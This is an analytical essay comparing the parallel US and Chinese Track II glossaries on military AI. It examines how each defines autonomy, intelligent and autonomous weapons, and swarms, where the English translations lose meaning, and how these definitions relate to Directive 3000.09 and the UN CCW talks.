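# Shared US–Chinese terminology and glossaries for military AI

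## Autonomy, automation and intelligent weapons

Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have met unofficially to discuss military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, convenes the American side, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) convenes the Chinese side. Such talks are known as a Track II dialogue, because the participants do not speak for their governments.

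In August 2024 each side published its own glossary of terms used in the talks. These are parallel glossaries: they share many headings, but each team wrote its own definitions instead of negotiating a joint text. A working group of Chinese experts compiled the Chinese glossary, which CISS published in Chinese and English. Two entries with matching headings can therefore describe different things, which matters when officials have to agree on a rule or explain an accident to the other side.

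### Two words for a machine that runs without people

When the American and Chinese experts met in Munich in February 2024, "autonomy and automation" was among the first six terms they discussed, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Many weapons terms in the two glossaries depend on one of these words, as do the rules both governments have proposed for autonomous weapons.

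The American experts, whose glossary Brookings (2024) publishes and updates online, took their definition of autonomy from the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI. Autonomy is a system's ability to reach goals independently, or with minimal human supervision, in environments that are "complex and unpredictable". They describe automation as "very similar to autonomy" and cite no source for its definition. An automated system also works with little or no supervision, but its task is narrower or more constrained and may be one part of something autonomous. In their example, an aircraft as a whole is autonomous because it finds its way through complex physical and military surroundings, while the subsystems that follow the route, avoid obstacles and keep the aircraft stable are automated.

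On this account, the same aircraft is both autonomous and automated, depending on whether one describes the whole or its parts. That is sensible engineering, but it does not clearly separate autonomy from automation. Obstacle avoidance, for example, is a narrow task, but it involves obstacles that a designer cannot foresee. The entry is headed "Autonomous control (semi-autonomous, fully autonomous)" but defines neither of the terms in brackets.

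The Chinese working group distinguishes autonomous from automatic control in entry 18 of Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), the Chinese edition of its glossary. Autonomous control (自主控制) is the ability to combine sensing, decision, coordination and action without human intervention, to make one's own decisions in an unstructured environment, and to keep executing control functions until a predetermined goal is reached. The definition of automatic control (自动控制) comes from a national dictionary of computing terms. It describes the use of added equipment to make some state or parameter of a machine or production process run automatically by a preset rule, without anyone taking part directly. A thermostat fits this definition well.

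The American and Chinese definitions of autonomy are similar. Both link it to environments that have not been prepared in advance, and neither requires a machine to choose its own ultimate purpose. They differ over supervision. Under the American definition, a drone remains autonomous while an operator monitors and occasionally corrects it. Read literally, the Chinese definition in entry 18 rules this out because autonomous control excludes human intervention. However, the Chinese experts are less strict in their entry on intelligent weapons, which refers to "a certain level" of autonomous decision-making.

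The two sides also define automation differently, the Americans by how narrow the task is and the Chinese by whether someone fixed the rule beforehand. Both definitions cover a thermostat or an old-fashioned autopilot. A neural network trained to steer around obstacles would count as automation under the American definition because its task is narrow, but it fits poorly under 自动控制 because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. This difference matters because much of the dialogue is about learned systems of this kind.

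A third Chinese definition, of "autonomous control system" (自主控制系统), makes the distinction between autonomy and automation even less clear. The working group took it from a 2000 military dictionary. It lists self-stabilisation first among the system's abilities, whereas in the American example, keeping the aircraft stable counts as automation.

### What the English edition loses

Readers of the Chinese glossary's English edition, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), will see little of this. It says automatic control "refers to an autonomous operation of machines" that follows a predetermined pattern, where the Chinese has 自动地 … 运行, "runs automatically". The translation thus uses "autonomous" to define automatic control, in the one entry meant to distinguish automation from autonomy.

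The English text describes automatic control as an autonomous operation without direct human intervention, which many English speakers would accept as a definition of autonomy. The word "autonomous" may come from confusing 自动 (roughly "self-moving") with 自主 ("self-governing"), which look alike because both begin with 自, "self". The English also weakens a second contrast. The Chinese text rules out human intervention (干预) for autonomous control and direct participation (直接参与) for automatic control, but the English uses "intervention" for both, with only the word "direct" to mark the difference.

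This error looks accidental. The English edition translates 自动 correctly elsewhere, such as in its descriptions of a robot that "automatically performs work" and an underwater vehicle that does its tasks automatically. Nothing suggests that the Chinese experts confuse the two ideas. But American officials who don't read Chinese, the readers who most need the entry, cannot catch the error.

Chinese scholarship distinguishes automation from autonomy. Huang (2020), in *智能武器*, describes states fielding intelligent autonomous weapons on the basis of earlier 自动武器, which Huang translates as "automatic weapon", although most English readers will picture a machine gun. Usage in conversation is looser. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication of the two delegations that opens with a contribution by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, Sun Chenghao of the Chinese team refers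 to "varying levels of automation in autonomous weapons". The phrase fits the American definitions, in which an autonomous system contains automated parts. However, the definitions published by Sun's own team treat automatic and autonomous control as different in kind, so levels of one do not measure the other.

### The other 自主

自主 also has a sense that neither glossary mentions. In industrial policy it describes a country that is self-reliant, most famously in the slogan 自主创新, which English writers translate as either "indigenous innovation" or "independent innovation". According to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, "independent" conveys Xi Jinping's wish to end China's reliance on foreign technology, while "indigenous" fits the older and milder aim of producing more at home. Media controlled by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tend towards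 the "independent" reading, with defence production in mind. Jeffrey Ding adds a third translation, "self-directed", and reports that a senior official at China's science ministry, when asked in 2006 what the phrase meant, rejected all the proposed translations and recommended just "innovation".

The machine sense of 自主 is just as common. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) lists 自主代理 and 自主智能体 among the Chinese names for AI agents, systems that act rather than only answer. These names stress that the system acts independently. Competing names use 代理 alone, which means a proxy who acts on somebody's behalf.

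Context usually shows which sense of 自主 a writer means. The word concerns supply chains when it precedes "innovation" and the machine when it precedes "weapon". But 自主 drone technology in a defence-industry text could have either meaning, and the glossaries could easily have included a line on the distinction. The two senses nearly overlap in the Chinese entry on autonomous weapons, which quotes China's 2022 working paper to the United Nations weapons talks. In that paper, the purpose of autonomy is to make a weapon depend less on people and on "external resources".

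### Intelligent weapons

智能武器 (intelligent weapon) is the broadest category of AI-related weapon in the Chinese glossary. Tsinghua CISS applies the term to weapons, weapon systems and related technical equipment that use AI, sensors, automation and similar technologies to gain some ability to make decisions, recognise and track targets, and attack. They may carry out combat or support it. The experts cite no military regulation for this definition. They write in a note that they compiled the entry from twenty years of Chinese scholarship and from the "basic logic" of such weapons.

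The working group could have used a more official definition, the entry for "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) in the PLA's 2011 dictionary. Kania (2020) translates that entry as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets "automatically". The working group cites a PLA dictionary from the same year for "weapons and equipment", but wrote its own entry for intelligent weapons. The new entry is broader because it includes supporting equipment, and it refers to degrees of autonomy instead of using the word "automatically". It also includes the policy view that intelligence extends human ability and that people should keep the necessary power to intervene when an intelligent weapon reaches a high level of autonomy. A weapon that prevents people from intervening presumably still counts as an intelligent weapon, though one that should not have been built, but the entry does not make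 this explicit.

The American glossary has the same heading, "Intelligent weapons", but the entry under it defines intelligence in unmanned systems. Brookings took the definition from a 2008 terminology document of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. It defines intelligence as having, and being able to exercise, "contextual autonomous capability". According to a note, engineers describe this capability along three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from human operators. Each axis has its own metrics, so the result is a profile of a particular machine rather than a yes-or-no classification.

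This definition compares robots more exactly than anything on the Chinese side, but it is an odd entry on weapons because it mentions neither targets nor force. A cargo drone that lands itself in bad weather has intelligence in this sense, while a crewed fighter whose software picks out targets does not, because it is not unmanned. All missiles are excluded too, because the American entry on unmanned systems, taken from an earlier edition of the same framework, expressly leaves out missiles, rockets and artillery. The American experts saw that this was awkward. They point out in a footnote that the Defense Department does count guided missiles as unmanned vehicles, and they quote the department's definition a few lines later.

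The Chinese and American terms cover different systems, although their headings appear to match. The Chinese term includes a missile that recognises its target, which the American text, read strictly, does not cover. The American text also includes unarmed robots, which a Chinese reader would not consider weapons.

### Intelligentized warfare

In current Chinese military writing, 智能 appears most often with the suffix 化, "-ize". 智能化 names a process that a whole armed force undergoes, and English writers have coined "intelligentization" for it. In an article translated in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, wrote that the army's main goal was mechanisation in the 1950s and "informatization", meaning networks and data, from the 1990s, and that intelligentization joined these goals under Xi.

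The Chinese government has never officially defined "intelligentized warfare". The Hudson Institute notes that China's 2019 defence white paper placed it "on the horizon" without defining it, and that Chinese researchers describe it as integrated war across land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, cyberspace and human cognition. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, also found that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. Doctrine has since filled some of this gap. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant picture of future conflict and included AI, autonomy, big data and "cognitive operations" in it.

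Robots are only part of this. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) reports that PLA writers expect joint decision-making by people and machines to become normal, with AI and human officers making up for each other's weaknesses in command. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, who sits on the Chinese glossary's working group, gives logistics, training and command as examples of what AI can improve. PLA Daily, the army's own newspaper, wrote in November 2026 that such technologies were entering every area of defence and army building (*智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*). A month earlier, it referred to "intelligent technologies, represented by AI" (*把握军事智能化发展时与势*), so 智能 is also somewhat wider than AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless treats the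 integration of AI into operations and strategy as the most important part of the programme.

English has no settled translation for these terms. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, write "intelligent" instead of "intelligentized", which reads better but makes a process sound like a quality. Journalism is less precise. Xi told a Politburo session in July 2026 that the PLA should gradually build an "intelligent military system" and make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, explained that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools". But in both glossaries an unmanned platform is one with no operator on board, so a drone that a pilot steers by radio qualifies even without AI.

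In military English, "intelligence" also means information about an enemy. Chinese has a separate word for that, 情报, which the Chinese glossary uses when it mentions drones for intelligence collection. So 军事智能化, the subject of the October article, has no particular connection to spying, though a reader who sees it translated as "military intelligence" might well think so.

For anyone drafting a joint text, 智能武器 (intelligent weapons) is a much narrower term than 智能化 (intelligentization). A limit on intelligent weapons would apply only to certain objects, so the intelligentization of staff work, supply and planning could continue without breaching it. The choice of vocabulary can also imply a judgement. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, describe the "AI-ization" (人工智能化) of American armaments as a threat to strategic stability, then recommend that China raise its own "intelligentized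 combat capability" (智能化作战能力).

### Clusters and swarms

Both glossaries have an entry whose English heading includes "intelligent cluster/swarm systems". The American entry, published by Brookings, defines a robotic swarm as a set of robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal. It defines an intelligent robotic swarm as a network of uninhabited vehicles that coordinate autonomously while a human directs the mission as a whole.

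The first definition in the Chinese entry comes from a 2022 national standard on AI vocabulary. It defines an "AI cluster" (人工智能集群) as a collection of computing units under unified control, such as accelerator chips or servers, with each server being a node. 集群 is an everyday word for a group of things. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, a reference list for translators, translates 产业集群 as "industrial clusters", such as those Shenzhen plans for semiconductors or smart robots. The working group seems to have looked up 集群 in the standard and copied the definition, although the entry is in a chapter on platforms.

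The second Chinese definition, of 群体智能 (swarm intelligence), is closer to the idea behind a drone swarm, although it does not mention drones. It comes from a 2022 textbook and describes many simple individuals that accomplish a complex task through simple cooperation. They need no central control and little information about the whole. This contradicts the preceding definition, in which a cluster has unified control.

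If the two governments agreed to announce swarm exercises in advance, it would be unclear whether the agreement covered an exercise in which one ground computer steers two hundred drones along separate paths. The drones do not cooperate, so they show no swarm intelligence in the Chinese sense. They "coordinate their actions", as the American wording requires, only if coordination by a central computer counts. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a PLA exercise in which software from the state arms maker Norinco sent out the drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, drew up strike plans and passed on firing information. This exercise would be similarly hard to classify, because on that description much of the intelligence is in the central software and little is in the drones.

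### A category without an entry

"AI-enabled weapon" is the phrase that experts on both sides now use most readily, but neither the American glossary, as updated in January 2026, nor the main Chinese one has an entry for it. The later Chinese supplements deal with risks. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) covers nine terms, and *Part II* (2025) covers only loss of control. Yet the 2024 Chinese glossary, in explaining human control, mentions "lethal AI-enabled weapon systems" alongside autonomous weapon systems, apparently as a different class. Qi writes of "AI-enabled weapons and military systems", while the Americans prefer "platforms". Sisson writes of AI-enabled military platforms and includes those that only gather or process data.

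The Chinese for "enabled" is 赋能, literally "to give capability", a broad term that leaves a lot unspecified. For example, the title of the November article in PLA Daily refers to intelligent technologies "enabling" the conversion of military theory into practice.

| Case | "AI-enabled weapon", read plainly | Chinese entry on intelligent weapons | American entry on intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
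| Missile whose seeker (the sensor that finds the target) recognises images | Yes | Yes | No, because missiles are not unmanned systems |
| Targeting software that fires nothing | Doubtful | Yes, if it counts as supporting equipment | No, because it is not an unmanned vehicle or device |
| Drone that a pilot flies remotely, with AI navigation | Yes | Doubtful, because the AI neither recognises targets nor attacks | Yes, to some degree |

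Whether the missile uses AI depends on the definition. Seekers that compare a camera picture with a stored image need no machine learning. The American definition of AI includes recognising patterns, so it might well cover them. The Chinese definition seems to exclude them, because it requires a system to perceive its environment, acquire knowledge and use it to get the best result, and a seeker with a fixed template acquires no knowledge.

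Targeting software is the case with the most at stake because it can influence whom an army attacks without firing a weapon itself. The Chinese documents suggest different answers on whether it counts as a weapon. The glossary's definition of "intelligent weapon" includes equipment that supports combat. But Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) treats AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems separately, with a scenario about misidentified civilian ships for the software and one about accountability in land warfare for the weapons. This separation reflects an older division. A Stanley Center paper on China (2020) sorts military AI into uses that improve existing weapons and uses that help with decisions or make them. Under the American definition, the software could count as part of a "weapons system", which includes all the related equipment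 that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. The Norinco product is a borderline case. It supports decisions if an officer must approve each plan before the firing data goes out, but if the data goes straight to the launchers, the product seems to be part of the weapon.

The Chinese entry lists autonomous decision-making, target recognition, tracking and attack, but does not make clear whether a weapon needs all of these or only one. It is therefore unclear whether the entry covers a drone whose AI holds its course when the enemy jams the radio link. The AI makes some decisions, but the pilot still finds the target and fires. A plain reading of "AI-enabled weapon" includes this drone, though few people who worry about military AI have it in mind.

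Colin Kahl of the American team, replying to Sisson in the joint publication, points out that it is extremely difficult to tell by observation whether a drone or a satellite has AI software, and he expects almost all military systems to use AI eventually. If that happens, "AI-enabled weapon" will mean little more than "weapon". Qi's suggestion that the two countries jointly declare that such weapons should be used "only under certain conditions" would then amount to a statement about weapons in general. Qi accepts that the principle might lack operational benchmarks but thinks it is worth having as a start.

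Two of Kahl's proposals differ in how much they depend on a shared definition of "AI-enabled". The first is advance notice of AI-enabled military exercises, such as those with drone swarms. It cannot work until both sides know which exercises count, and the Norinco case suggests that they would disagree early on. The second would require a human to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between the two forces, "including by AI-enabled platforms". This pledge would cover every weapon, so it does not depend on what "AI-enabled" means. Drafters do not have to define the type of machine when they can attach a duty to an act, such as opening fire.

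## Autonomous weapons

### The American definition

Both governments have written officially about autonomous weapons, so the experts had more to copy from than for intelligent weapons. The American experts copied a definition, and the Chinese experts copied an argument about which weapons to ban.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once somebody has "activated" it. Systems that an operator can override also count, provided they need no input after activation to pick and attack their targets.

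The directive does not define "activated", but the word "further" shows that the definition disregards everything people do up to and including activation. Somebody always takes part, if only by switching the weapon on. Even if an officer has spent days choosing the area and hour of an attack, the weapon is still autonomous if it then finds its own targets.

Selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A specific group consists of particular objects, such as one flight of enemy aircraft or one formation of tanks. A type of object, even a single model of tank, is not a specific group. An operator who sends a weapon against a particular tank formation has therefore selected the target. If the operator instead sends the weapon against any tank of a certain model in a valley, the weapon selects the target.

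"Engage" has no entry either. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic (a shell, for example) or non-kinetic, so a non-lethal weapon can count as autonomous. To be autonomous, a weapon must also select its targets without an operator. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator decides which targets to attack, but software may find, track and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and guide the missile to its target.

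The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is least clear for "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch. Such a missile homes in on whatever its seeker finds, which looks a lot like selecting a target. The Pentagon still counts it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the targets they chose. The autonomous category depends on what a weapon can do, while the semi-autonomous one depends on what people intend it to do, so a change of tactics could move the same missile from one category to the other.

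A weapon still counts as autonomous when an operator supervises it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version of the directive uses "human operator" and the 2023 version uses only "operator". The change has no effect because the new version defines an operator as a person. Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection, draws the same conclusion.

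The directive excludes some weapons, including cyber weapons, unguided munitions and mines. Excluding mines narrows the definition's coverage, because an armed mine attacks whatever sets it off, with no operator involved.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons as a class. Its definition determines which weapons need extra approval. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, chiefly supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review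 for urgent military need.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. In 2026, Sari still cited the 2023 text as the American definition, as did Brookings in its January glossary update.

### An entry without a definition

The Chinese entry, number 6 in the glossary, is headed 自主武器系统 (autonomous weapon systems). Beneath the heading, Tsinghua CISS printed passages from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In these passages, China explains what autonomy is for, argues against a general ban, and proposes how countries should sort autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. None of the passages explains what makes a weapon autonomous, so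 a reader cannot tell from the entry whether the term covers a particular missile.

The 2022 paper contains something closer to a definition, which the working group left out. In it, China proposed that the talks focus on weapons with "autonomous killing capabilities", meaning autonomous platforms with a lethal payload. This is circular because it reuses "autonomous", but American readers would at least have learned from it that China excludes weapons that cannot kill. China also asked the UN experts to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons aimed at equipment and those aimed at people. The Chinese glossary does not draw these distinctions for autonomous weapons, although a glossary is a natural place for them.

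A definition like the American one is possible in Chinese. In a Chinese-language paper for an earlier round of the same talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross described weapons that can select and attack targets (选择和攻击目标) without human intervention (ICRC 2016). The working group could have written something similar but quoted its government instead, perhaps because any definition of its own would have gone beyond official policy, though the glossary does not give a reason.

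### The five marks

The marks of an unacceptable weapon are in a different place, under entry 2, "weapons system". There are five:

- Lethality (致命性): the weapon has a payload and other means sufficient to kill.
- Full autonomy (全自主性): nobody intervenes in or controls the weapon at any stage of its task.
- No means of termination (无法终止性): once the weapon has started, nobody can end its operation.
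- Indiscriminate killing (滥杀性): the weapon kills and wounds regardless of conditions, setting or target.
- Evolution (进化性): by interacting with its environment, the weapon teaches itself new functions and abilities beyond what people predicted.

An acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy but must always remain under human control. People must be able to use it safely and reliably and to halt it at any time. It must also follow the humanitarian law principles of distinction (telling fighters from civilians), proportionality (weighing civilian harm against military gain) and precaution.

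China had already proposed the same five marks in 2018 as the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, which calls that definition "somewhat narrow". Under the 2018 proposal, a weapon that lacked even one of the marks was not a lethal autonomous weapon. Under China's 2022 position, such a weapon could still be one, but it fell outside the class that China wanted to ban. China also stated in 2022 that its classification would not hamper further discussion of the definition. Its diplomats had therefore stopped treating the marks as a definition by 2022, two years before the glossary printed them in place of one.

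The glossary does not make clear whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. In the UN paper, China proposed a legal ban for systems with "all of the five characteristics". The glossary omits that sentence and keeps only the statement that unacceptable weapons 应满足但不限于 ("should satisfy, but not be limited to") the five characteristics. 满足 is the usual verb for meeting a set of conditions, so a Chinese reader will probably assume that all five are required. "Not limited to" then allows for a sixth condition, which would narrow the class further. An English reader could easily take the same words to mean an open list of warning signs, to which others might be added to widen the ban.

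### Four weapons

The table compares how the American definition and the Chinese marks apply to four cases. Two involve a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Its crew has specified an area and a type of radar to attack, but not a particular radar. The last column applies a stricter test, which China has not proposed, under which lethality and any one other mark are enough.

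| Case | Directive 3000.09 | Chinese marks present | Banned if all five are required | Banned if lethality and one other are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | Autonomous and operator-supervised | Lethality | No | No |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars and that nobody can recall | Autonomous | Lethality, full autonomy, no means of termination | No | Yes |
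| The same munition with a recall link | Autonomous and operator-supervised | Lethality | No | No |
| Armed drone that chooses its targets and goes on learning in unforeseen ways, but that its operator can stop | Autonomous and operator-supervised | Lethality, evolution | No | Yes |

The ship's gun is the oldest kind of weapon discussed here. The ICRC noted in 2016 that forces already used defensive weapons that, once activated, select and attack incoming missiles, rockets or mortar rounds. The directive calls such a gun autonomous but exempts it from senior review if it protects a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and fires only at objects. Chinese experts might not call it autonomous, because it follows a preset rule. Their glossary describes automatic control that way, and the 2022 paper treats automatic weapons as a separate kind. American and Chinese officers could therefore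 agree that the gun is acceptable but disagree about whether to list it as an autonomous weapon.

The munition that nobody can recall is harder to classify. It plainly meets the American definition, because a type of radar is not a specific group of targets. It has three of the five Chinese characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, since it is lethal, works alone after launch and cannot be stopped. It lacks the other two because it does not learn and attacks only radars rather than killing regardless of target, although it may not be able to tell whether a radar stands next to a hospital. It is therefore not in the unacceptable class. It is not in the acceptable class either, which requires that people be able to halt the weapon at any time. China's proposal to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones therefore does not cover it.

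The munition would be harder to classify if it had a timer that brought it down after an hour. The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop the attack or ask the operator, and a timer might well satisfy that requirement. It is unclear whether the timer would also count as a "means of termination" in the Chinese sense, because the third mark does not specify that a person has to use such a means.

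A recall link does not affect whether the munition is autonomous in the American sense. It adds at most the label "operator-supervised", and only if it lets operators intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. In Chinese usage, the same link can make the weapon acceptable. The difference is smaller in combat than in theory, because an enemy will try to jam the link. If a munition loses its link for ten minutes, nobody can halt it "at any time", but it keeps the American label because that label depends on what the designers intended.

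The American definition does not mention learning. The drone is autonomous because it selects targets, whether or not its software changes. Learning matters later, in the approval process, because a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not make clear whether this applies to changes the weapon makes to itself in the field. The Chinese text gives more weight to learning, but only if the results surprise people. If the engineers predicted what the drone would learn, it does not have the fifth mark. China acknowledged in its paper that autonomy and evolution both needed more specific criteria.

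None of the four weapons has all five marks, and it is hard to think of one that would. Such a weapon would have to be a lethal machine that nobody can stop, that attacks without regard to its target and that develops abilities its makers did not foresee. No army has an obvious use for a machine that would endanger its own side. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth mark alone would make using the weapon illegal. A treaty could still ban building or owning it, but if the ban covered only weapons with all five marks, a state could keep its weapon by fitting an off switch.

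The opposite reading, that any single mark is enough, cannot be right either, because lethality alone would make a rifle unacceptable. The stricter test in the last column avoids both results. It would ban the munition that nobody can recall and the drone that learns in unforeseen ways, but not the ship's gun. The five marks could therefore support a real ban, but the word "all" in the 2022 proposal prevents this.

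### A narrow ban and a broad definition

China gave several reasons for keeping the ban narrow. Much of the technology also has civilian uses, and China argued that a wider discussion would raise more disagreements and make any result less likely. It divided an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and pointed out that autonomy in some of these steps does not necessarily make the attack indiscriminate. A general ban might therefore deprive countries of legitimate defences and even peaceful technology. Its model was the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits one kind of laser weapon but not other military lasers.

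The point about legitimate defences is a good argument against banning everything in the American definition, which includes the ship's gun, but a poor one for requiring all five marks. A ban on lethal weapons that nobody can stop would not affect the gun or any reconnaissance drone. China's forces also stand to gain from a narrow ban. Under the proposal, each country would decide how to regulate acceptable weapons, so the parts that bind everyone would restrict very little that China is likely to build.

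The American definition is broad because it serves a different purpose. The directive's stated aim is to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements, and it lists software errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations among the possible causes. These can cause a disaster in any weapon that picks its own targets, whether or not it learns or has an off switch, so it makes sense to cover all such weapons and then exempt the familiar ones. A broad definition also puts little burden on the Pentagon, because weapons that meet it are reviewed. If they were banned instead, the navy would have a strong reason to ask for a narrower definition.

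In the UN talks, the United States has opposed such a ban. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia, among others, rejected new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. According to a Tsinghua CISS report on the talks, the United States and its allies prefer "good practices" to a treaty because they believe that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not exist yet, that people have meaningful control over current weapons, and that technical progress will reduce the remaining risks. The first belief is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which calls the ship's gun autonomous. It makes more sense if "fully autonomous" means something like the second Chinese mark, with nobody in control at any stage.

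Other comparisons have found the same division between broad and narrow definitions. The ICRC preferred to begin with a broad definition so that experience with existing weapons could inform the debate about new ones. Supporters of narrow definitions wanted to concentrate on the weapons that worried them most, and some of them separated "highly automated" from "autonomous" weapons. Many experts replied that the technology had no clear line between the two and that both raised the same legal and ethical questions. This is a problem for the Chinese paper, which relies on a distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons that it does not define. Sari quotes the Pentagon's wording alongside other formulations, including one from the UN talks. They all test whether a weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention, a test that the five marks do not include.

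### Ending, halting and intervening

Translation adds another difference in the most important condition in the table, whether people can stop the weapon. The Chinese term for the third characteristic, 无法终止性, combines 无法 (unable to), 终止 (end) and a suffix like "-ness". The UN paper translates it clumsily but correctly as "impossibility for termination". The English edition of the glossary, also from Tsinghua CISS, uses "Irreversibility".

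In English, an event is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects. That is true of any killing, including one by a weapon that can be switched off. The English edition itself uses "reversibility" in this sense a few lines later, where it describes how people recover from non-lethal weapons. The short explanation after the heading, "No means to terminate once activated", will make the intended meaning clear to a careful reader, but someone who copies only the five headings onto a slide will lose the intended meaning of the third.

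The main condition for acceptable weapons is translated worse, because the surrounding text doesn't correct the error. In Chinese the condition is 人类可随时中止其运行, "people can halt its operation at any time". The wording in the UN paper is "can be suspended by human beings at any time", but in the English glossary these weapons must "allow human intervention at any time". An operator who can change a drone's route can intervene in its mission without being able to stop the attack. The Chinese experts know the difference, since their entry on controllability lists the powers to intervene (干预), halt (中止) and end (终止) separately. An American who has only the English edition could conclude that a munition is acceptable even if its crew can redirect it but can't stop its attack.

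The Chinese terms 中止 (to stop something that may later resume) and 终止 (to end it permanently) are both pronounced *zhōngzhǐ*, so an interpreter in a meeting can tell them apart only from context. China's written paper describes unacceptable weapons as impossible to terminate (终止) and acceptable ones as possible to suspend (中止). Read literally, a weapon that its crew can destroy in flight but cannot pause fits neither description. China probably did not intend this, and most people would agree that destroying a munition halts it.

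These errors seem to have arisen because the working group retranslated part of the paper. Entry 6 of the English edition follows the UN's English so closely that it repeats the misprint "Parities" for "Parties". Entry 2, which contains the five marks, cites the Chinese text in its footnote, and its English differs from the UN's. The entry's wording is better in two places. "Full autonomy" keeps the 全 (full) of 全自主性, which the UN paper translates as just "autonomy". For the fifth mark, "exceeding human prediction" is closer to the Chinese 预测 than the UN's "exceeding human expectations". China is concerned about a weapon that develops in ways its makers did not foresee, whereas "exceeding human expectations" could also describe one that merely performs better than they hoped.

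Neither English version has much claim to be authoritative. China labelled the UN wording an "Unofficial Translation" when it first released the text in July 2022. The UN document of 9 August has the same text, without that label but with the note "English only".

### The working definition in the UN talks

While the two teams compiled their glossaries, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts was drafting its own description. In July 2024, a month before both glossaries appeared, its draft nearly matched the American definition. It referred to a weapon system that "after activation, can select and engage a target", according to Article 36 (2024), a campaign group that commented on the draft.

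The group has since changed the wording. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". It retains the condition that no person intervenes. The group had reached provisional consensus on the text's wording, with the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was. China takes part in the group, so it had at least not blocked the description at that stage.

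Some feared that the extra verb, "identify", would narrow the description. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament meetings, recorded that the Chair had put the verb back into the text and added a subparagraph to address this concern. If a weapon must do all three things, a government could argue that its radar-hunting munition does not "identify" anything, because engineers loaded the list of radar signatures beforehand. The Chair also removed a passage that defined "lethal", which left the word in the category's name without a stated meaning. China treats lethality as the first characteristic of these weapons, while the Pentagon does not require it.

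At the group's session in September 2026, the Chair answered delegations' questions about the phrase "specific group of targets" in the draft, according to a United Nations transcript. The Chair said it meant a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system decides which members of it to attack, the draft's description still covers the system. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction, with nearly the same example. The munition in the table would count as autonomous under both texts, with or without a recall link.

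The description was contested to the end. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the session's documents separate suggestions from the Chair, dated 31 August, on paragraph 25, which contains the description. A revised draft of the whole report followed three days later. ICRC (2026) urged governments that month to keep the paragraph and not reduce its scope, because the rest of the draft depends on it.

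If this description is kept, Chinese and American experts will have a third text they can both refer to, and it will answer the question left unanswered in the Chinese entry. The description does not require the five characteristics, so a government can accept it and still argue that only weapons with all five should be illegal. China could therefore use it without giving up its 2022 position.

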